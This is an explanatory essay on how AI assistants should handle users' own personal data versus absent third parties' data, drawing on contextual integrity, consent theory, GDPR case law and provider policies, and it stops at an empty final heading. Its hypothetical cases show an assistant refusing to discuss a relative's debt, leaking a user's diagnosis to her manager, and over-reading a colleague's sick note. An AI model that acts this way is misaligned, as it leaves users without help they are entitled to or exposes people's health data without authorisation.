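# Should an AI assistant treat a user's own personal data differently from other people's?

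## Whose data an assistant handles, and how to describe a flow of information

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that runs on a large language model and answers requests in ordinary language. People use assistants to draft letters and get advice, and some now let them read email, search files and send messages. Much of the information assistants handle is personal data, meaning information about a person who could be identified, by name or otherwise. Some of this data is about the user, but a good deal is about other people, who usually don't know the conversation is taking place. The companies that build assistants have to decide whether their assistants should treat the two kinds of data differently.

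### What an assistant can see

Early chatbots answered questions and kept nothing afterwards. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in assistants that take actions, the privacy worry then was that a model would repeat something it had memorised from its training text. That worry remains, because training leaves a model with facts about many people that nobody in the conversation has to supply.

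An assistant learns about its user's life from what the user writes and any files they attach, but most of what it knows now comes from other sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a written statement of how a model should behave that the company uses in training, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. One label is "tool". A tool is a program the assistant can call, for instance to fetch a web page, and its output is added to the conversation as a new message. This output, called a tool result, can include search results, emails, calendar entries and database rows.

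These labels record where a text came from, but they don't reliably show whom it describes. OpenAI puts the "user" label on whatever people type and also uses it as "a catch-all" for other material the model should see. A message with that label might contain two lines the user wrote about herself, or a long email thread that other people wrote about each other.

Assistants can also have memory, which carries information from one conversation into later ones. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, standing instructions from the user, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96 percent of the entries without a request,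 and 35 percent of the users had health information in memory. The sample is small, but the 96 percent figure is high enough that a larger sample would probably also show the system creating most entries without a request.

An assistant connected to a user's accounts also handles data about other people in the user's life. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced a Google feature that lets the Gemini assistant use a person's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. The feature is off by default. Google first offered it to paying subscribers in the United States and opened it to free users there less than two months later (The Keyword, 2026). Woodward, a Google vice president, gives examples from his own life that involve his family. A question about tyres led Gemini to photos of the family's road trips. He also warns that Gemini might wrongly infer from hundreds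 of golf course photos that a user loves golf, when he is there only because of his son.

Users often share intimate information with chatbots. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these users, 47 percent had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35 percent had discussed their personal finances, and 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email or search history in return for better answers.

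### The people in the picture, and Maya's case

The user is the person giving the assistant instructions in the conversation. There is often also an operator, the business that deploys the assistant, such as an airline that puts one on its customer service page. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operator" for companies and individuals who access the model through Anthropic's programming interface, typically to build a product. OpenAI's nearest term is "developer". One party can be both operator and user, such as a programmer who builds an app only for their own use.

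Anthropic calls itself, operators and users "principals", the parties Claude acts for and whose instructions it gives weight to. Claude should still take into account the interests of people who are not principals. Emails, documents and search results are not principals either, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. This grouping does not determine which information belongs to whom.

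In data protection law, the data subject is the person whom a piece of personal data is about. Users are often the data subjects of what they type. An absent third party is a data subject who is neither the user nor present in the conversation, and so cannot agree or object to what happens in it. If an assistant translates between a tourist and a pharmacist, the pharmacist is a third party but not an absent one, because they are there and can object.

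Take Maya, who uses a general-purpose assistant on her phone. The company that makes the model also runs the app, so it is also the operator. Maya tells the assistant she has epilepsy because she wants help fitting her medication around a long flight. In another conversation, she says her brother has run up a gambling debt and asks how to raise it with him. Later, she connects her inbox so the assistant can find meetings and draft replies. The inbox contains a sick note that a colleague sent her because Maya arranges cover for their team.

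Maya's epilepsy is self-disclosed data, and she is both the user and the data subject. Her brother is the data subject of the information about his debt and an absent third party, although Maya provided all of that information. The colleague is also an absent third party, but Maya never mentioned the sick note. The assistant finds it in a tool result, perhaps while looking for something else.

Whom the data describes is a separate question from how it reached the assistant. The same inbox could hold a letter from Maya's own neurologist, which would be a tool result about the user. If Maya pasted the sick note into the chat, it would arrive as a user message but still describe her colleague.

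### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is the theory that an information flow respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A familiar alternative sorts facts into public and private, or harmless and sensitive, and protects the private or sensitive ones. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity in a law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She wanted to address surveillance in public places, including by cameras and shopper cards, which the leading theories of privacy handled badly. She borrowed the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into spheres, each with its own standards of fairness, and applied it to information.

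The 2004 version of the theory has two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what is appropriate to reveal in a given setting. For example, a patient properly tells a physician about a bodily complaint but not about investments, and the reverse is true with a financial adviser (Zimmer 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. Friends tell each other nearly everything, but a friend who repeats it to a third person does wrong. Breaching either kind of norm breaks contextual integrity. The theory needs both because even if Maya's brother willingly told her about the debt, that does little to settle whom she may tell.

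In later work, beginning with a 2010 book, Nissenbaum replaced this pair with a more exact scheme. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, explains that she chose the word "flow" for its neutrality, since "share", "collect" and "disseminate" all bring assumptions with them. An information flow is one passage of information from one party to another, and it has five parameters:

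- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the data subject;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidence, consent, sale or legal duty.

People are identified by their roles, such as physician, patient, employer or friend, because norms attach to roles. All five parameters need a value. Nissenbaum argues that if one is missing, the description is ambiguous and people will fill the gap differently.

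Maya's epilepsy can illustrate the scheme. Suppose a neurology clinic sends her a form before an appointment, and she has the assistant fill it in, including her diagnosis. A week later, she asks the assistant to email her manager that she cannot come in on Thursday. To explain the absence, the assistant adds that she is seeing a neurologist about her epilepsy. Later, Maya decides she should stop working nights and asks the assistant to tell her manager about the epilepsy and request day shifts.

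| | Form for the clinic | Email about Thursday | Request for day shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Assistant, writing for Maya | Assistant, writing for Maya | Assistant, writing for Maya |
| Recipient | Her neurologist | Her manager | Her manager |
| Data subject | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| Type of information | Epilepsy diagnosis | Epilepsy diagnosis | Epilepsy diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | None that Maya agreed to | At Maya's request, to change her hours |
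| Verdict | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Appropriate |

The fact and the data subject are the same in all three columns, but the verdict changes between the clinic and the email about Thursday. That email is a leak, meaning a disclosure by the assistant that breaks the norm or policy governing the flow. The last column shows that an employer can sometimes receive health information appropriately. The recipient is the same as in the email, but a different transmission principle makes the flow acceptable.

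If privacy means secrecy, Maya gives up some of it on the clinic's form in exchange for treatment. Under contextual integrity, she loses none. The case for keeping diagnoses from employers also goes beyond the harm to any one patient. Nissenbaum points out that if people fear that what they tell a doctor will be passed on, they may lie to their doctors, keep switching doctors or avoid them altogether, and medicine then fails to serve its purpose.

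Under the theory, an evaluator first checks whether a flow of information fits the norms already entrenched in a setting, and starts with a presumption in favour of those norms. The evaluator may override that presumption after considering who gains and loses, then ethical and political values, then the purposes of the setting. These considerations may support a flow that the data subject would refuse, such as a report of an infectious disease to health officials. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may find this starting point naive, because practices often become entrenched when they suit the powerful. Her reply, which is more a hope than a rebuttal, is that careful evaluation is as likely as anything else to expose such cases.

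Assistants raise a more practical difficulty, because no long custom governs what one may tell a piece of software about a brother's debts. Nissenbaum now accepts that many new practices have no sensible precedent, and that an evaluator can instead map the five parameters and then weigh interests, values and purposes directly. But even the mapping is awkward here, because it is unclear who the recipient is when Maya types to her assistant. Taheri and colleagues interviewed twelve disabled adults in the United States about disclosing their disabilities to assistants, and found that they saw the same disclosure as having two possible recipients, a listener who does not judge and a company that holds data. Whether they told the assistant more or less than they would tell a human depended on which one they had in mind. The assistant's memory also changed the transmission principle, because something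 said for one task became available for every later one.

Survey evidence does not fully support the theory either. Tran and colleagues asked 300 people to each rate 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an outside body. Informed consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details changed the ratings. The type of recipient, such as a hospital or a technology company, made no detectable difference, and neither did the purpose or the kind of content. One explanation they offer is that people objected to any such sharing. Earlier scenario studies by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum, however, did find people sensitive to all five parameters. The scheme can still describe flows, but users' intuitions may be too coarse to supply a norm for every combination of parameters, and a developer who wants one will have to work it out.

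### Acquiring, using, storing and disclosing

A flow runs from one party to another, but an assistant can also use and store data between receiving it and passing it on. Nissenbaum reports that Anupam Datta, who worked with her on formalising the theory, pressed her to add use as a sixth parameter because American health and finance rules refer to use so often, and that she was increasingly persuaded. For assistants, it helps to separate acquiring data, using it to answer the user, storing it, and disclosing it to someone else.

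The assistant could do all four with the sick note. Suppose Maya asks what time Thursday's meeting starts, and the assistant opens every recent email to find out, including the sick note. It has now acquired the colleague's health data. This is over-acquisition, which means reading or retrieving more personal data than the task needs, whether or not any of it is later disclosed. The next day Maya asks which shifts need cover, and the assistant consults the note and answers that her colleague is away until Tuesday. This is an appropriate use of the note. If the assistant then saves the diagnosis to memory, it has stored health data that the question about shifts did not require it to keep. If it drafts a message to the whole team that gives the diagnosis as the reason for the absence, and the message goes out, it has disclosed the diagnosis.

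Existing products already treat these acts separately. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT users can choose "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a fact but leaves the original source in place. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Google's Gemini reads a connected inbox to answer requests, but Woodward writes that the company does not train its models directly on that inbox. It does train on data such as users' prompts and Gemini's replies, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. Training on a conversation is best thought of as a kind of storage that the user cannot inspect.

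Use and disclosure can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI notes that memory may shape a web search, for example when someone's dietary preferences refine a search for restaurants. If Maya asks for a hotel and the assistant searches for one near a hospital with an epilepsy unit, the answer goes to Maya, but the query goes to whoever runs the search service. Lahjouji and Colaco list several ways information can leave an assistant before the final answer, including database queries, details passed to tools, and messages to other AI agents. A filter that checks only the reply to Maya would miss all of these.

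An assistant can also err by over-refusing, which means declining, or answering less fully, when the requested flow was appropriate. Anthropic takes this error seriously and writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". Suppose Maya asks how to bring up the gambling debt with her brother, and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss another person's finances. Answering would have revealed nothing about him to anyone new, and Maya is left without the advice she came for. The assistant would make a milder form of the same mistake if it gave her a gambling helpline number and ignored everything she said about the debt.

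## Whether the data subject should change the rule

A developer could write one rule for all personal data, or a looser rule for what a user, Maya, says about herself and a stricter one for what she says about her brother. Four views bear on this choice. On the consent view, Maya can waive her own claim to privacy but not her brother's. On the contextual integrity view, the data subject is only one of five parameters that determine whether a flow of information is appropriate, so it can be wrong to share Maya's data and acceptable to share her brother's. On the harm view, the rule should depend on who gets hurt and how badly. On the joint-ownership view, much personal data is about several people, so it may not belong to any one of them.

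### The consent view

Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, defined privacy in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as a claim to decide for oneself when, how and how far information about oneself reaches other people. The holder of a claim can waive it, which changes what others may do. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares this to entering a house, where the owner's consent turns a trespasser into a dinner guest. The neighbours can't give that consent, even if they know the owner well.

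On this view, Maya waives her claim when she mentions her epilepsy, and the assistant may use the fact to help her without asking whether she is sure. When she mentions the debt, the assistant should hold back, because the only person who could waive the claim is absent and probably doesn't know about the conversation. The rule is short and easy to test, and it lets people talk about their own health without being patronised.

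Taken literally, the rule would stop Maya from getting any advice about her brother, and it would also stop most memoirs and a good deal of ordinary complaint about relatives. Volokh (2000), in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*, argued that a right to control information about yourself is also a right to stop other people from speaking about you. He was writing about American free speech law, but the point applies more widely. He did accept that people can bind themselves by promising confidentiality, so a defender of the consent view could reply that perhaps the brother has no claim against Maya talking about him, only a claim against her breaking a confidence. But then the answer depends on the terms on which he told her about the debt, and very little on whose debt it is.

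Emergencies cause a similar problem. If Maya finds her brother unconscious beside an empty pill bottle, she should tell the assistant and the ambulance crew everything she knows about his health. Defenders usually reply that he would consent if he could. That may be true, but it is a guess about what is good for him, and he has not consented.

The rule can be too loose with Maya's own data. She told the assistant about her epilepsy to plan a flight, which doesn't give it permission to tell her manager. A defender of the rule can correctly answer that consent covers a particular recipient and purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, likewise defines consent as specific and informed. But Maya never stated the limits of her consent, and hardly anyone does. The assistant has to infer them from what people in her position normally expect, so it can't apply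 the consent view without some account of those expectations.

### Two objections to consent itself

Some critics doubt that consent works even when people are deciding only for themselves. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, describes a legal approach that gives people notices, access to their data and a chance to agree or refuse, and leaves them to weigh the drawbacks and benefits. He gives two kinds of reason why they can't. The cognitive reasons are that few people read privacy notices, fewer understand them, and the way a company frames a choice affects what people choose.

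His structural reasons apply even to a careful and well-informed person. One is scale, since people deal with too many organisations to manage each relationship. McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American internet user would need more than 200 hours a year to read the policies of the sites they visited. Another is aggregation, because harmless pieces of data can combine into something revealing years later. When Maya asks about her flight, she can judge whether the answer is worth mentioning her epilepsy, but not what a company might one day infer from that message and several hundred others.

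Solove would still have the law ask people for consent, because regulators who overrode every poorly informed choice would take away choices that people value. He calls this conflict the consent dilemma. In *Murky Consent* (2024) he proposes treating most privacy consent as a weak licence. It would let a company use the data but impose duties on it, including to be loyal to the person and not to defeat their reasonable expectations.

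The objection also applies much more to some acts than to others. When the assistant takes Maya's epilepsy into account to answer her question, she can see this and stop it, so her consent is about as good as consent gets. Her consent to storage and training is weaker because their effects come later and she can't observe them. A developer can accept Solove's criticism and still let users speak freely about themselves, as long as it doesn't treat that openness as consent to everything else.

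Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) raise a different objection in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*. Even if everyone who disclosed information did so knowingly and freely, their disclosures would expose people who had refused. They call this the "tyranny of the minority". One of their examples is the American retailer Target, which compared the purchases of women on its baby gift registry with those of other customers and found about 25 products that together signalled pregnancy. It could then score how likely other shoppers were to be pregnant, even if they had told it nothing. Mislove and colleagues (2010) found a similar effect among Facebook users in *You Are Who You Know*. When as few as 20 percent of users revealed certain attributes, the researchers could infer those attributes for the others with high accuracy, because friends tend to resemble one another.

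An assistant's provider is well placed to do the same. If enough users describe how they found out about a relative's gambling, the provider could learn the signs and spot them in the conversations of people who never mention gambling. It might detect Maya's brother's gambling from his own conversations, even if neither he nor Maya ever told the assistant about it.

One reply is that every generalisation about people works this way. Medical studies of volunteers reveal something about the health of everyone who resembles them, and few people think the volunteers wronged anybody. Any wrong comes later, when someone applies the generalisation to a particular person, as Target did when it acted on its pregnancy scores. This suggests limiting what companies infer and do, and leaving Maya free to talk. Barocas and Nissenbaum draw the related conclusion that consent can permit limited departures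 from existing duties but cannot replace those duties. They compare data consent with consent to surgery, where patients sign a form they only half understand but can rely on the duties that bind surgeons whatever the form contains.

### The contextual integrity view

Contextual integrity supplies those background duties as norms. Under the theory, whose data it is affects whether sharing it is appropriate but can't settle the question alone, since Maya's diagnosis could go to her neurologist but not to her manager unless she asked.

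Suppose Maya asks the assistant to tell her manager why a shift will be empty and to include the diagnosis. The assistant should include it if the diagnosis is Maya's own, but it has a reason to leave it out if the diagnosis is her colleague's. The colleague sent the sick note so that Maya could arrange cover, and the manager needs only the dates for that.

Swapping Maya's diagnosis for her colleague's changes the data subject and therefore also the transmission principle, because the diagnosis no longer travels at the subject's request. This is the main reason the data subject matters so much in practice. A user who is also the data subject can authorise a flow just by asking. When the subject is an absent third party, the flow needs another transmission principle, such as the confidence in which the brother spoke, a family's need to look after him, or a legal duty. The consent view is right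 about the cases where the user's permission is enough, but wrong that nothing else can make a flow appropriate without the subject's permission.

Sharing a person's own data can also be wrong when they have agreed to it. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to request genetic information for underwriting, even from applicants who are willing to provide it. The ban protects other applicants, so it is not simply paternalistic. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes how people with good results have a reason to reveal them in return for better terms. Once they do, those who stay silent look as if they have something to hide, so the next-best group reveals too, and eventually anyone who stays silent is assumed to have bad results. Each person willingly discloses only their own data, but together these disclosures leave no one with a real choice.

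Contextual integrity makes Maya's privacy depend partly on other people's customs, and someone who favours the consent view may object to that. But in most settings the custom is that adults decide whom to tell about their own lives, so following the theory means following Maya's wishes. The two differ mainly where a person can't refuse freely, or where one person's consent puts pressure on others. A more serious weakness is that the theory doesn't rank violations. Giving a manager Maya's diagnosis and giving him her home phone number may both break a norm, and an assistant needs to know which is worse.

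### The harm view

The harm view supplies a ranking. Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, sort the damage that misuse of personal data does into seven types: physical, economic, reputational and psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, to equal treatment and to relationships. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove argues that the law should attend to harm and risk and stop relying on lists of sensitive categories, because ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts and sensitive data often does no damage. In its simplest form the view has an assistant estimate, for each person a flow could affect, how likely harm is and how bad it would be. It multiplies the two, adds the results, and compares the total with the benefit:

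*expected harm = Σ (probability of harm to person i × severity of harm to person i)*

Whose data it is does not by itself change the risk. If Maya asks the assistant for advice about her brother's debt, the risk to him is small, because nobody who knows him learns anything. If the assistant emails their parents about it, the risk is large. Emailing Maya's own diagnosis to her manager might do more damage than discussing her brother's debt with her in the chat, so a rule that relaxes whenever users talk about themselves would protect her too little.

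The US Supreme Court took a version of this view in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked 8,185 people in the class as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to outside businesses, and the Court let those people seek damages. The other 6,332 could not, because a misleading alert kept in a file had not caused them concrete harm. By this reasoning, an assistant injures people when it discloses their data, but mostly not when it reads or stores it.

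Many people will find the harm view too narrow. Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as it was. You never find out and lose nothing, but he has still wronged you. An assistant that reads the colleague's sick note when Maya has asked only for a meeting time acts much like that stranger. A defender can reply that a general practice of needless reading does cause harm, since some of what assistants read will leak and people who know about the practice will write less freely. This reply is plausible, but it requires weighing the harm of general practices instead of single acts, and the harm view then leads to norms much like those contextual integrity starts with.

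The harm view must also account for people who choose to risk harming themselves. An assistant that only minimises total harm might refuse to send Maya's request for day shifts because disclosing her epilepsy could hurt her career. John Stuart Mill would have objected, since he argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others can justify interfering with someone, but that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Under a harm view that follows Mill, whose data it is therefore matters, and Maya may take risks with her own information that she may not take with her brother's. This is close to the consent view but improves on it by leaving her free to discuss her brother in ways that don't endanger him.

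### Joint ownership

The positions so far assume that each fact belongs to one person. In *Boundaries of Privacy* (2002), the communication scholar Sandra Petronio sets out a theory that covers facts belonging to several people. The theory, communication privacy management, describes how people handle private information in families, friendships and workplaces. People believe they own information about themselves and make rules about who may have it. When they tell someone, that person becomes a co-owner, with responsibilities. The co-owners then have to agree who else may know, how much each of them may reveal, and who may take part in deciding. They often leave these rules unspoken. Unclear or broken rules lead to what Petronio calls boundary turbulence, such as a family row over who told whom.

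Her theory describes the brother's case well. The debt was his secret until he told Maya, who then became a co-owner of it, with a problem of her own to deal with and a duty to treat what he said carefully. If he asked her not to tell their parents, that is a rule between the two of them, and an assistant that knows about it should not draft a message to the parents that ignores it. If she has lent him money, part of the story is even more clearly hers.

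When Maya names her epilepsy diagnosis, she also reveals a little about her brother's health. *Familial Risk of Epilepsy* (Peljto et al., 2014) found that parents, siblings and children of people with epilepsy develop it about three times as often as the general population. Genetic data reveals much more about relatives. *Identity Inference of Genomic Data Using Long-Range Familial Searches* (Erlich et al., 2018) estimated that a database covering 2 percent of a population could match nearly anyone in that population to a third cousin or closer relative. Maya also shares other people's data when she pastes in a family group chat and asks for a summary, because each message belongs to its author, describes several relatives and answers something another person wrote.

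Computer scientists and economists study the same problem under the name interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on other people's decisions. Biczók and Chia (2013), in *Interdependent Privacy*, examined Facebook apps that asked users for access to their friends' information. The user got the benefit of the app while the friends lost some privacy, which economists call an externality. In the best-known case, which came to light later, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and Facebook estimated that the data of up to 87 million people may have reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica as a result. Acemoglu and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model how other people's sharing affects the price of your data. If your friends' data already reveals much of what a company wants to know about you, you gain less by withholding your own, so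 you will sell it for less. Prices fall for everyone, and people share more than is good for them as a group.

The obvious objection to joint ownership is that it doesn't settle disputes between the owners. Giving each owner a veto would keep Maya from discussing her own family, while letting each do as they like would protect nobody. Petronio's theory describes how people negotiate and was never meant to decide whose wishes should prevail. An assistant also can't negotiate with someone who is absent.

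Courts tend to weigh the interests on each side of such disputes without giving anyone a veto. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that an examiner's comments on an exam script can be personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. In *DB v General Medical Council* (2018), a patient wanted to see an expert report on how his doctor had treated him, and the doctor objected. The report was about both men. The Court of Appeal in England ruled by a majority for disclosure and rejected a rule that the objector wins by default when the interests are evenly balanced. An assistant can use a modest version of this method. It can ask what stake the user has in the information, follow any rule the user mentions, and look more closely at requests that would pass the information to somebody new.

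### What European law requires of the user

The GDPR applies the same principles whoever the data subject is, but it exempts some people who handle data. Under Article 2(2)(c), the regulation does not apply to an individual acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Because of this "household exemption", people don't need a legal basis under the GDPR to keep a personal address book.

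The Court of Justice set the main limit on the household exemption in *Lindqvist* (2003), a case under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer catechist in a Swedish parish, made web pages at home for people preparing for confirmation. She described 18 colleagues without asking them, giving their jobs, hobbies and in some cases phone numbers. She also wrote that one had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. She took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues objected, but a Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor. The Court of Justice held that the foot injury was health data and that the exemption did not cover her pages, because anyone on the internet could read them.

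In *Ryneš* (2014) the Court narrowed the exemption again. František Ryneš had installed a camera on his family home in the Czech Republic after repeated attacks on it. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. The Court held that a camera covering public space, even partly, is not a purely household matter. Data protection law therefore applied, though Ryneš could still argue under it that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his family. The Court also observed that private correspondence and address books fall under the exemption even when they incidentally concern other people's private lives.

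That observation covers Maya's conversation about the debt fairly well. She is seeking advice on a family matter, and she keeps her exemption even though her brother is absent. If she had the assistant post his story on a public forum under his name, she would be in Lindqvist's position. The sick note is a harder case because Maya holds it to arrange cover at work. Recital 18, an explanatory passage in the GDPR's preamble, limits the exemption to activities with no connection to a profession or business. She probably can't rely on the exemption for the note, and her employer is likely to be responsible for how she uses it. The exemption therefore depends on the setting and on how widely the data is shared, not on whether the data is her own. In that respect it resembles contextual integrity more than the consent view.

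### Why the provider is not exempt

The company that runs Maya's assistant can't share her exemption. Article 2(2)(c) covers only individuals, and under recital 18 the GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. This makes sense because Maya talks about one brother to solve one problem, while the provider keeps similar stories from millions of users on its own servers and may decide to use them for its own purposes, such as training. Under the GDPR, whoever decides the purposes and means of processing is a "controller" and has to meet a controller's duties.

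WhatsApp let users upload their phone's contacts, including people who had never joined, and argued that it handled those people's numbers only on its users' behalf. The Irish Data Protection Commission disagreed and treated WhatsApp as the controller. In 2021 it fined the company 225 million euros, in part because WhatsApp had not properly informed non-users. WhatsApp contested the decision in court.

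When a controller obtains personal data from someone other than the data subject, Article 14 requires it to tell the data subject who it is, what data it holds, where the data came from and why it is using it, normally within a month. On its face, this covers Maya's brother. But the provider may know him only as "my brother", and would have to find out who he is to notify him. The notice would also reveal that Maya had been discussing his debts. Article 14(5) excuses a controller when informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided it protects their interests in other ways, including by publishing the information. In practice, providers publish a general notice that the brother will probably never read.

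Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of the data a controller holds about them, but Article 15(4) says the copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Suppose the brother asks the provider for everything it has on him, and the relevant record is his sister's private conversation. To find it, the provider would have to search other people's conversations for mentions of him. Handing it over would expose her, but refusing outright would leave him with a right he can't use. Recital 63 discourages a blanket refusal, so the provider might confirm that it holds information about his finances and withhold her words, though even that could tell him who had been talking.

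The provider's legal basis also depends on the data subject. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives "a contract with you" as the basis for processing prompts to provide a response. That covers Maya's own data, but Article 6(1)(b) requires the data subject to be a party to the contract, and her brother isn't one. For his data, the company needs another basis, most likely its legitimate interests, which it must balance against his. Health data needs a further exception under Article 9. Maya can give explicit consent for data about her epilepsy but not for her colleague's health data, and none of the other exceptions obviously fits a sick note that an assistant finds in an inbox. The consent view is strongest in this part of the law, but it leaves providers with a problem they have not publicly solved.

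### What providers tell people who are not users

Providers' documents reflect this gap. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use made users warrant that they had all the rights and permissions needed for what they typed in. Read strictly, this would require Maya to get her brother's permission before asking the assistant how to talk to him. The warranty lets the company blame Maya if she doesn't, but it can do little to protect her brother.

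Most of the controls belong to the account holder. According to OpenAI, users in Europe can delete chats, switch off memory and choose whether their content trains models. Anyone can write to the company to exercise statutory rights, including the right to object to processing that rests on legitimate interests. OpenAI's policy also says that if a user chooses to upload their contacts, the company checks which of them use its services and tells the user if others join later, so it handles the details of people who have never dealt with it.

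Anthropic addresses non-users more directly. In its current notice on model training, it explains that its services may incidentally process their data and lists the rights they may have, such as access, deletion, correction and objection. It warns that these rights are limited and that requests about training data are complex to carry out. Its training data includes conversations that users have opted in or submitted as feedback, and conversations flagged for breaking its rules. Maya's settings can therefore determine whether her brother's debt becomes training data, while he has no equivalent setting, only a right to object afterwards to something he doesn't know about. Anthropic also asks for evidence of authority when one person makes a request on behalf of another, so Maya would need her brother's authority to file a deletion request in his name, even though she needs nobody's authority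 to type in his debt.

Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), since replaced, distinguished more sharply between self and others. It quoted a training principle that favoured the response with the least private information "belonging to others". That rule depends on the data subject, but it is crude, because the best answer to Maya's question about her brother has to mention him. The current notice drops the quotation and lists privacy among several values that Claude may need to weigh.

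### Whether the Digital Omnibus changes any of this

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade press article. The proposal is not yet law. Final negotiations can begin only after Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

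The household exemption and the duty to inform absent people look safe so far. The June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contained no amendments to Articles 2, 14 or 15. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the October text also keeps the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The June draft would affect access requests indirectly, through a change to Article 12(5) that would let a controller refuse a request, or charge for it, if it could demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. That might matter to a brother who wants his sister's conversations to use in a family dispute.

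The larger change is a new article that would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI systems. The Vienna privacy group noyb objects in *AI*, a statement of 23 October, that this would reach people who have never been customers of an AI company, and that it would make such processing lawful more or less automatically. The first point is correct and bears directly on absent third parties. The second goes too far because, as KIberblick points out, the company would still have to balance its interests against those of the data subject. The safeguard for people like Maya's brother is still weak. He would keep the right to object under Article 21, but he could use it only if he knew that his data was being processed.

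The proposal would also create a narrow exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident. Companies would have to remove such data when they find it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. In a recital to the June draft, the Council of the EU specified that the exception does not cover sensitive data that people provide to an AI system, or that the system acquires, while it is in use, which rules out both Maya's epilepsy and her colleague's sick note. If the final law keeps that wording, providers will still need another legal ground for processing the sick note.

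### Four cases to explain

Any acceptable position has to account for at least these four cases.

| | Appropriate flow | Inappropriate flow |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya's own data** | Maya mentions her epilepsy, and the assistant uses it to help her time her medication on a long flight. | The assistant tells her manager about her epilepsy when she asked it only to report an absence. |
| **Someone else's data** | Maya describes her brother's debt, and the assistant advises her on how to raise it with him. | The assistant gives her colleague's diagnosis to the whole team when they need only the dates. |

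The consent view gives the right answers in the top row, provided that consent covers only a particular recipient and purpose, and it rules out the message to the team. It gives the wrong answer on the advice about the debt, because the brother agreed to nothing and the assistant should help anyway. The harm view gives the right answer there, since the advice may help him and reveals nothing about him to anyone he knows. It is unreliable on the right-hand side, because both disclosures were wrong when the assistant made them, even if the manager and the team turn out to be kind and perhaps nobody is hurt. Joint ownership explains why Maya may discuss a debt that has become her problem too, and why a colleague's note comes with duties, but it adds little about her flight.

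Contextual integrity explains all four cases. In the two appropriate ones, the information goes to someone who can help, on terms that fit how it was first shared, while in the two inappropriate ones it goes to people who don't need it, on terms nobody accepted. The theory can explain them partly because it includes ideas from rival views: consent is one transmission principle among several, a fact can have more than one data subject, and harm helps to settle cases that custom doesn't. An assistant should therefore apply the same rule when the information is about someone other than the user. The user's consent is often enough for their own data, but it can't authorise a flow on an absent person's behalf, so the assistant should look for another reason why that flow would be appropriate.

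## Handling what users say about themselves

When a user tells an assistant that she has epilepsy, the assistant should use that fact to help her. It shouldn't refuse, warn her about sharing health information or ask whether she is sure she wants to share it. This is the right default whenever the assistant is replying to the user who disclosed the information, because the reply doesn't reveal it to anyone new. The provider already received the diagnosis when she sent her message, and a guarded reply doesn't change that.

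The default is not enough when the assistant writes to someone else on behalf of a user with epilepsy, brings up her epilepsy from saved memory in an unrelated conversation, or infers something sensitive that she never said.

### What a guarded answer loses

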